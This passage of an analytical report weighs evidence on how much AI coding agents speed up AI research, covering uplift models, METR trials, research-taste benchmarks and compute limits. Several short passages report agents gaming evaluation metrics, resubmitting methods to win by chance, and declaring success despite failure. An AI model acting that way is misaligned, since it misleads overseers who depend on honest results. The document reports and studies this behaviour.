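| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code then requires each hour of coding to become far more productive, which frees nearly all their coding time for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers code for most of the week. Part of the eightfold increase then comes from the extra hours of coding, so coding itself is only four or five times faster, but researchers get more value from each gain in speed. METR's interactive chart accompanying the analysis, *Uplift is insensitive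 to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, shows that uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that, for small changes in σ around 1, the two effects cancel exactly when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to eight. If output per person rose to 20 times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and 6.0 with σ at 2, so the method will become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

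Estimating researcher uplift from coding uplift also works far less well than the reverse. The AI Futures Project assumes a coding uplift of 20 for an automated coder. If researchers split their time equally between coding and other work, that means a researcher uplift of 1.9 if σ is 0, 4.5 if it is 1 and 10.5 if it is 2. A company that triggered safeguards at a coding uplift of 20 could therefore be responding to a modest improvement in research or a very large one. Code output is more informative than coding uplift because it also reflects how much time researchers choose to spend on coding, which depends on how useful they think more code is.

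The row for perfect complements is impossible. If every finding takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, there is no point in writing more code than the thinking can use. A researcher who used to spend half their time coding, and can now do it instantly, has twice as many hours to think. That allows twice as many findings, which need twice as much code, so no coding tool would lead a sensible researcher to write eight times as much.

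Kwa also concludes from the table that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a coding uplift above 23 seems too high for mid-2026 and Anthropic's staff seem unlikely to spend less than 17% of their time coding. A value that high would rule out the strictest form of the view that judgement is a bottleneck which faster coding cannot relieve.

But someone who is confident that good research needs code and judgement in nearly fixed proportions could instead take the eightfold increase as a sign that staff are writing code of little use. The model can't be used to tell which reading is right, because it assumes that people divide their time well. Data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their weeks would help. If they still spend about the same share of their time coding as they did before AI, σ is close to 1.

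The value of σ also affects whether coding is indispensable, as the rule-out test assumes. In this model, a researcher who produces no code gets nothing done if σ is 1 or less, but can still get something done if it is higher. So the closer code and other work are to perfect complements, the stronger the case for treating weak coding as evidence of safety, and the less a very large coding uplift adds to research. Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 allows σ to be on either side of 1. The stronger reason to think coding is indispensable is that current AI research methods require a program to test an idea.

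### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

All of this assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is as useful as one written in 2024. Kwa gives three plausible reasons why it might not be.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of programming tools, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If the same was true at Anthropic, the real increase in code was 8 ÷ 1.83, or about 4.4 times. The square root of 4.4 is 2.1, so uplift falls from 2.8 to 2.1.

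Kwa also has a more cautious model, in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold increase would mean routine code became about 23 times faster to write and important code less than three times faster. This gives an uplift of 2.5, or between 2.3 and 2.7 for other plausible divisions. After the correction for wordiness, the range is 1.8 to 2.1.

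The timing of the increase suggests that wordiness does not explain most of it. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models do not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But when agents write code faster than anybody can read it, people may not notice that it has become bloated.

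A second possibility is that much of the new code does something new but not very useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have done this work by hand. Production functions account for some of this, because in them each additional line adds less value than the one before, but the new code could be even less useful than they imply.

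In October 2025, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, similarly guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. One reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge, so for this to be true, quality would have to have fallen a lot. This only partly answers Redwood's point, since well-written code can still be unimportant.

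An example from Anthropic shows how hard it is to value work that people would probably not have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably never have had anyone spend four years on this, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of that engineer's normal work, and counting them as four years would greatly exaggerate the uplift.

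The third possibility is that people spend their time badly. Directing agents can be more fun than reading papers or planning, and a researcher may keep doing it after the useful work is done. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one bad incentive, but staff could still overuse agents because they enjoy it.

In the simplest model, uplift is below 2 only if the real increase in code is less than fourfold, which would mean that more than half of the reported eightfold increase is illusory. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, thought this quite possible. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has almost no value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and uplift is about 1.6. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but objected to concluding so much from a single measurement.

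The code figure is also an average for everyone who contributes code, so a few very heavy users could raise it a lot. It includes people who work on Anthropic's products, and if they account for most of the increase, research has sped up less than the average suggests.

Kwa's calculation understates the speedup in one respect, because it counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5. The assumption that researchers spend half their time coding is a guess, and both corrections for quality are uncertain, so a range from about 1.5 to 3 seems more reasonable than any single number.

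### METR's trials with programmers

Experiments that compare work with and without AI avoid some of these problems, and METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

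The slowdown finding is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and the developers had little practice with them. But the developers also overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to be careful with later figures based on self-reported productivity.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR 2026). The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believed that AI had probably sped developers up more than this, but that the trial could no longer measure how much.

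The design failed because AI had become too useful. In a randomized trial, developers have to do some tasks without AI, and more of them were refusing to take part for that reason. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

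Other problems appeared after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who used several agents at once worked on something else while they waited, and could not say how long any one task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, such as the amount of documentation or testing, depended on whether they could use AI.

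METR listed several replacements, including giving everyone the same task, which it later did in its trial of Claude Fable 5. Fixed tasks stop participants from choosing what to leave out. But they also stop participants from taking on different work because code takes less effort to write, as Anthropic's engineers seem to have done. Such a trial can therefore measure coding uplift fairly well, but it can hardly measure researcher uplift.

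### Speed and value in METR's survey

In May 2026 METR published a survey that tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of work from its effect on the value of work. Between February and April, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, researchers and managers, about both. Speed can be measured by asking how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value by asking, for example, how long it would have taken without AI to deliver equally valuable work, whatever the tasks.

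The median answer was a 3-times increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-times increase in value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap like this. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, that speedup counts toward the speed they report, even if the dashboard adds little to the project.

The same respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These figures are probably somewhat too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, and was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part,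 so the sample was not random.

In a poll Anthropic ran in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees on its research teams was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra projects such as dashboards. METR suspects that many people still thought of the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

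Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what 4x would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if all its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they work now, without getting tired. The post argues that a gain this large would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. The 4x figure seems more likely to measure speed than value.

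The survey and Kwa's calculation therefore point to similar numbers, although they use different data and share few assumptions. A gain in value of up to twofold among technical workers generally is consistent with a slightly higher figure at a company whose staff had early access to the strongest models. Neither supports a fivefold or tenfold researcher uplift from coding agents by mid-2026. Faster coding had made individual researchers much more productive by the standards of ordinary office software, but the effect was not close to that of multiplying the research workforce. AI progress would speed up even less, because it also depends on computing power.

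### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

According to OpenAI's September 2026 report, the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the total working time of the research staff. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio measures how much people use agents. The value of what the agents produce could be much smaller than that of three extra colleagues per researcher, because an agent may spend an hour on a dead end or waiting for a program to finish, and several may work on the same problem in case one of them succeeds.

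The number of experiments per person is a more relevant measure. Among staff who ran any experiments, it rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of agents, but OpenAI's chip supply had also grown a great deal, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from faster coding. They also do not show whether the extra experiments were as informative as the earlier ones.

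Agents also save time for people who are not using them. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Requests for help also fell in one of the main support channels, with no sign that people were asking in another human-run channel instead. Engineers who used to answer these questions can now do other work. An estimate based only on each researcher's own coding would leave out this gain.

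In the six months before the report, researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. How much this reduces the coding speed-up depends on how long they spent helping, which OpenAI did not report. If a task would take a person six hours and the agent needs half an hour of help, the person works 12 times as fast. If it needs three hours of help, the person works only twice as fast. For someone who used to spend half their time coding, Amdahl's law gives overall speed-ups of 1.8 and 1.3.

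Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. This follows from Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the share of time spent on everything else rises from 50% to 91%.

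Code review has already become one such bottleneck at Anthropic, where agents produce code faster than people can review it. The company now has Claude check every proposed change, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Automatic review can therefore relieve part of the bottleneck, and more of it as models improve. Outside engineering, Anthropic says that staff working with AI also come up with many more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and people still have to decide which are worth the effort.

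## Research taste and experiment design

As researchers spend less of their week coding, more of their work is judgement. The fourth premise of the argument for coding thresholds is that AI will soon acquire this judgement too, or that research can speed up without it. By late 2026, the best models could design experiments at least as efficiently as human experts when the problem was fixed and had a clear score. There is much less evidence that they can choose worthwhile problems.

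### How research fails when the code is perfect

Researchers have to choose a question before they do any programming. Suppose a team spends a month finding the best order in which to show training examples to a small translation model, and every run works. If the company has stopped building translation models, it has no use for the answer, even though the answer is correct.

A badly designed test can also waste good code. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of experimental judgement, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models some tasks without telling them how their work would be scored. Claude Opus 4.5 usually checked its progress on examples set aside from its own training data. Its scores on these often predicted the real results poorly, so it was working towards the wrong target.

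Researchers can misread even a sound test, because training the same model twice from different random starting values produces slightly different scores. The strongest human experts in TasteVal measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with new random values, so it could easily mistake random variation for a real improvement.

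Researchers must also decide when to stop an experiment. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and could drop an idea as soon as it looked poor. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and typically cancelled it only if the program had a bug, so bad ideas usually ran to the end if the code worked.

### What a better hit rate is worth

If one idea in 20 works, a team that cannot tell good ideas from bad has to test an average of 20 for each success. The average is 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of tested ideas that work. A team that selects ideas well enough to double *p* needs half as many experiments for the same number of successes.

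Faster coding saves less than better research taste. Suppose testing one idea takes ten hours of coding, ten hours of other human work and 200 hours on a chip. The table shows what one success requires on average.

| | Ideas tested | Coding hours | Other human hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 200 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Coding twice as fast | 20 | 100 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Instant coding | 20 | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
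| Hit rate doubled | 10 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |

Doubling coding speed cuts the human time from 400 hours to 300, while doubling the hit rate cuts it to 200. Instant coding would also cut it to 200, but would use twice as much computing power as doubling the hit rate.

Better selection may take more thought, but with the doubled hit rate, the team could spend 20 extra hours on each idea before it used as much human time as at the start. It would still save half the chip-hours. The example also treats all successes as equal, when one idea can be worth ten others, which makes selection even more valuable. But a hit rate cannot rise above 100%, so selection alone could never speed up this team more than 20 times. Doubling the hit rate may also be harder than doubling coding speed, which AI had already done several times over at some companies.

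### Judging research proposals

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, attributed acceleration to engineering execution more than to research judgement. That fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' output.

AI agents have shown similar weaknesses when attempting whole projects. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six agents attempt four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that an experimental venue for AI authors accepted. The agents repeatedly showed weak taste in experiment design and declared success despite obvious failure. Some of their other faults, such as losing track of earlier work on long tasks, had little to do with taste. The agents were also older than those Kirgis and colleagues tested.

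*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to isolating the choice of question by testing whether a model could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

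They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose it 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at general agentic work, scored close to 50%.

Even Fable 5's lead may be partly luck. A model that guessed would get 60% or more of 92 pairs right about one time in 25, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. But Fable 5 scored only 48% at low effort, and more effort improved its score by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which suggests it was doing more than guessing.

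Some of the errors arose because the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, although the scoring guide advised against this. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, compared with the nine expected by chance. When Baig and colleagues hid the research question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap without any improvement in judgement.

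The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions and filtering, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 23% they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

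Baig and colleagues tested models released between about October 2025 and August 2026. All except Fable 5 scored near chance, so most of the newer models showed no clear gain over the older ones in this kind of judgement. But with so few pairs, each score was uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

### Designing experiments against human experts

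An experiment has a measurable result, so researchers can test skill at designing experiments without relying on opinion. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal also separates this skill from coding. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the outcome. The human experts used the same coding agent, so neither side gained from being better at programming.

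The benchmark has eight unpublished problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for training and running AI, for up to 40 hours within five days. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two of them tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

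Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing power a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. A model that gets there in 20 hours when the expert takes 40 has a compute multiplier of 2, which has the same effect on computing costs as the doubled hit rate in the earlier example. The multiplier was about 0.03 for GPT-4 (2023), 0.84 for Opus 4.8, and 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

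This is the best evidence that AI's experimental judgement has caught up with people's, at least on small problems with good feedback. It is stronger evidence of efficiency than of discovery. Newer models mainly reached a good solution sooner. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

The models also used familiar methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined published techniques. The experts invented nothing either, as 72% of their submissions combined published techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, or these problems may not require invention.

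The clear scoring helped the models. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four problems by removing the scoring program and the data for checking progress, so the model had to build its own measure. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models because the experts had not attempted the harder versions.

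Taken at face value, the drop is smaller than it looks, because at the recent pace a model would make up a factor of two in about three months. If unclear goals do no more harm than this, they will not hold AI back for long. However, the models still had a specific problem to solve and could rely on somebody having a sensible way to score it. A team choosing its next project doesn't know which problem to solve or whether anyone has a sensible way to score it.

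### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, let agents search for solutions on a larger scale. They studied ten ways a model can misbehave, such as deceiving people, revealing private information or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each one, five agents based on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to fix the problem in a small open model. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

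The agents proposed about 160 methods per failure on average. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, without significantly reducing the general abilities that Chen and colleagues measured. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents' search took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea.

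Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unequal. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates their performance. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a larger difference for deception, with agents closing 85% of the gap and people 20%, but it seems to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

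In another experiment, which bears more directly on taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from one of the human ideas and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. If agents can easily try 150 methods and improve on the best, the quality of the first idea hardly matters.

The same approach worked on a more open-ended question, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, they closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, after 800 hours of agent work costing about $18,000. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 5 also improved an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, closing 65% of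 the safety gap in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after full training closed 72%. The agents can therefore help with production models, though Chen and colleagues measured only the same ten failures.

In the study of ten failures, people still chose the questions and designed the tests before the agents searched for answers. They chose which failures to study, checked that the benchmarks were valid, kept one test hidden and decided how much loss of ability was acceptable.

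Some agents also tried to exploit the tests. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent, which described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", understood random variation but used it to get a better score instead of a more reliable result.

People can miss such behaviour even when they know the task. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a project by Arcadia Impact in which an experienced researcher failed to notice an agent gaming its metric. In another of the project's runs, the agents reached the top of the metric almost immediately, so the metric could no longer separate better ideas from worse ones.

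Anthropic has also compared models with its own staff during ordinary research, rather than on a prepared benchmark. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos did so in 60%. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because earlier results rule out many possibilities.

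### The argument from mathematics

Progress in mathematics suggests that AI may not need to choose good questions to transform a field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) describes how models struggled with school competitions in 2024 but in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They did so by combining great persistence with wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that the models solved the problem without that ability.

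Patel then argues that asking good questions matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more than a hundred solved puzzles. AI companies mainly want training methods that produce more capable models for less money, even if no one understands why they work. A machine that worked through thousands of small conjectures would add little to mathematical understanding, but one that did similar work in machine learning would be extremely valuable.

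The researcher Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define the metric first, and that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a target that models cannot game. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good metrics already exist. A company training a language model can measure how well it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. A better learning method also usually helps with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also worked for images.

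Patel also had a student compare public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and synthetic text. Researchers needed no expertise in other subjects to make those improvements, so Patel expects automated researchers to make them too.

This argument is strong for work that already has a good measure, such as filtering data or making training programs more efficient. An AI with ordinary taste could speed up that work, which is a large part of what AI companies do. The argument is weaker for the rest, because predicting unseen text is only a useful goal once someone has chosen the text, and a company that changes its training data has to decide what it wants the model to be good at. The team in the duplicates project had a score for mathematics, but without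 a control the score was misleading.

Errors are also easier to find in mathematics than in machine learning, because a computer can check a finished proof easily and with certainty. A training method can look better by luck, or improve a small model but not a large one, and finding out takes more experiments. Forecasters who have considered the same progress still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

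### Learning taste, or doing without it

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested that models could acquire research taste by predicting the results of experiments before running them. Any large AI company has thousands of past experiments to use as practice. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. They compared the models' errors with those of a naive forecaster that assumes each experiment will score the same as the last one. Some of the variation is random, which sets a minimum error for any forecaster. By 2026 the best models had closed about half of the gap between the naive forecaster's error and that minimum.

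If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap only in late 2030. That is slow compared with the rise in the compute multiplier, but companies may not yet have trained their models specifically for this. Good habits may also be easy to encourage. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. It used computing power about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, although the confidence interval included the possibility of no improvement.

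This kind of practice teaches a model about experiments that finish quickly. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one fix could require many long runs. Choosing a research programme is even harder to learn from. A company may not find out for a year whether it chose well, and may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

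A company with enough computing power could try every idea instead of relying on taste, but it would still have to recognise which ideas worked. Suppose it tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good. If the test detects every good idea but also passes one bad idea in twenty by chance, the company gets 50 real successes and about 48 false ones. Repeating the experiment on all 98 should leave only two or three false successes, and adds about a tenth to the number of experiments. This is simple if the researcher, human or AI, thinks to do it, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated its experiments.

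Repetition removes random errors, but not a fault in the test. Repeating the duplicates experiment a hundred times without a control would give the same wrong answer each time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about safety research. It argues that AI agents doing this research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. When tasks are hard to supervise, people can misjudge the agents' work and miss errors.

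Trying everything therefore substitutes for taste when experiments take few resources and the measure of success is reliable. Anthropic's ten alignment failures met both conditions because people had selected and prepared them that way. The problems in TasteVal also met both. The two conference questions that Kirgis and colleagues set did not, and the agents made elementary mistakes in designing tests for them. AI research includes plenty of both kinds of work, but nobody has measured the proportions well.

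The fourth premise holds for a substantial part of AI research. A company could plausibly make much faster progress on well-measured problems by using models that are poor at choosing questions, as long as people choose the questions. No test has yet shown that models have the abilities needed to replace those people, but TASTE is too small and too dependent on hurried opinions to show that models lack them.

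The evidence is less favourable to an early-warning trigger, which needs a useful gap between coding and the other skills. At the recent pace of improvement on TasteVal, a model that needs four times as much computing power as an expert is two doublings, or about six months, from matching the expert. Given the uncertainty in that pace, it could take from three and a half to ten months. A company that needs six months to strengthen its security would have to start preparing while its models still seemed clearly worse than people at designing experiments.

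## Computing power for experiments

Faster coding does not make experiments run faster. In the duplicates project, agents might write the filter in an hour instead of a week, but training the three models would take the team as long as before. The fifth premise of the argument for coding thresholds is that a shortage of computing power does not cancel the gain from faster coding. In mid-2026 the shortage probably reduced that gain a good deal without cancelling it. Whether it would also limit a much larger gain depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of chips, which nobody has measured well.

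### What companies use their chips for

R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments rather than for the final training run or serving customers. The company uses it to test new ideas in trial runs of various sizes, generate synthetic training data, and train models that it never releases.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three AI companies' spending on computing power for research and training went on final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. At all three companies,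 most of the money went on finding out what to do in the final run.

Many ideas need a large trial because small trials can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. Epoch AI points out that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became very important with models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A small trial of the duplicates filter could mislead in either direction. For example, a small model sees only part of the dataset during training, so it loses nothing when the filter deletes a tenth of the documents, but a large model that needs every document might get worse.

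Companies therefore test ideas in stages. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, each with a thousandth of the computing power of a final run, then the best 20 with a fiftieth each, and the best five with a fifth each. The tests together use one and a half times as much computing power as the final run, and the last five use two-thirds of that. Coding agents could easily produce 1,000 ideas for the first stage, but the company would still have enough computing power for only a few tests in the last.

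Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, even when the total includes the chips that served customers. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between serving customers and all research and training. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and training half, experiments used about 45% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power was $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

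These budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a simple formula for combining labour and computing power, which Kwa uses to convert researcher uplift into progress:

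progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are measured relative to their starting levels. A 1% increase in labour raises progress by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in computing power raises it by about 0.45%. This is the Cobb-Douglas production function again, with computing power in place of "other work".

Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic was 2.8. With the same chips, progress would be 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. To double the pace of progress, a company would need a researcher uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa thinks that would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

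More chips also increase research effort. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. OpenAI's chip stock grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If research had kept a constant share of those chips, the growth would have raised OpenAI's research effort about as much as making every researcher ten times as productive.

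Progress sped up by far less than that, because improvements become harder to find and much of the extra effort only keeps the pace steady. The formula is best read as comparing a company's progress with what it would have been at the same moment without AI or without the extra chips. The exponents are also Greenblatt's judgement. If labour's exponent were 0.4, the same 2.8-fold uplift would speed up progress only 1.5-fold.

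### If labour cannot replace chips

Greenblatt's formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, to 1. This means researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips with more labour, for example by planning each run more carefully. If σ is below 1, they eventually run out of ways to save computing power, and progress approaches a ceiling however productive they become.

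The general production function used earlier for code and other work also applies here, with Greenblatt's exponents as the weights on labour and computing power. With σ at 0.5 and no new chips, multiplying labour by *L* multiplies progress by 1 ÷ (0.55/*L* + 0.45), which is Amdahl's law for a job in which 45% of the work cannot speed up. Even infinite labour would make progress only 2.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.45). The table gives results for other values, with the same weights and a fixed number of chips.

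| σ | Progress with a 2.8-fold uplift | Progress with a 10-fold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Impossible | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Impossible | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.61 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 | None |

The results in the second column are close together, except for perfect complements. A company with a 2.8-fold uplift could not easily work out σ from its own pace of progress, because the difference between 1.6 and 1.8 is smaller than the error in any current measurement. The value of σ matters much more at a 10-fold uplift, but by then it may be too late to prepare.

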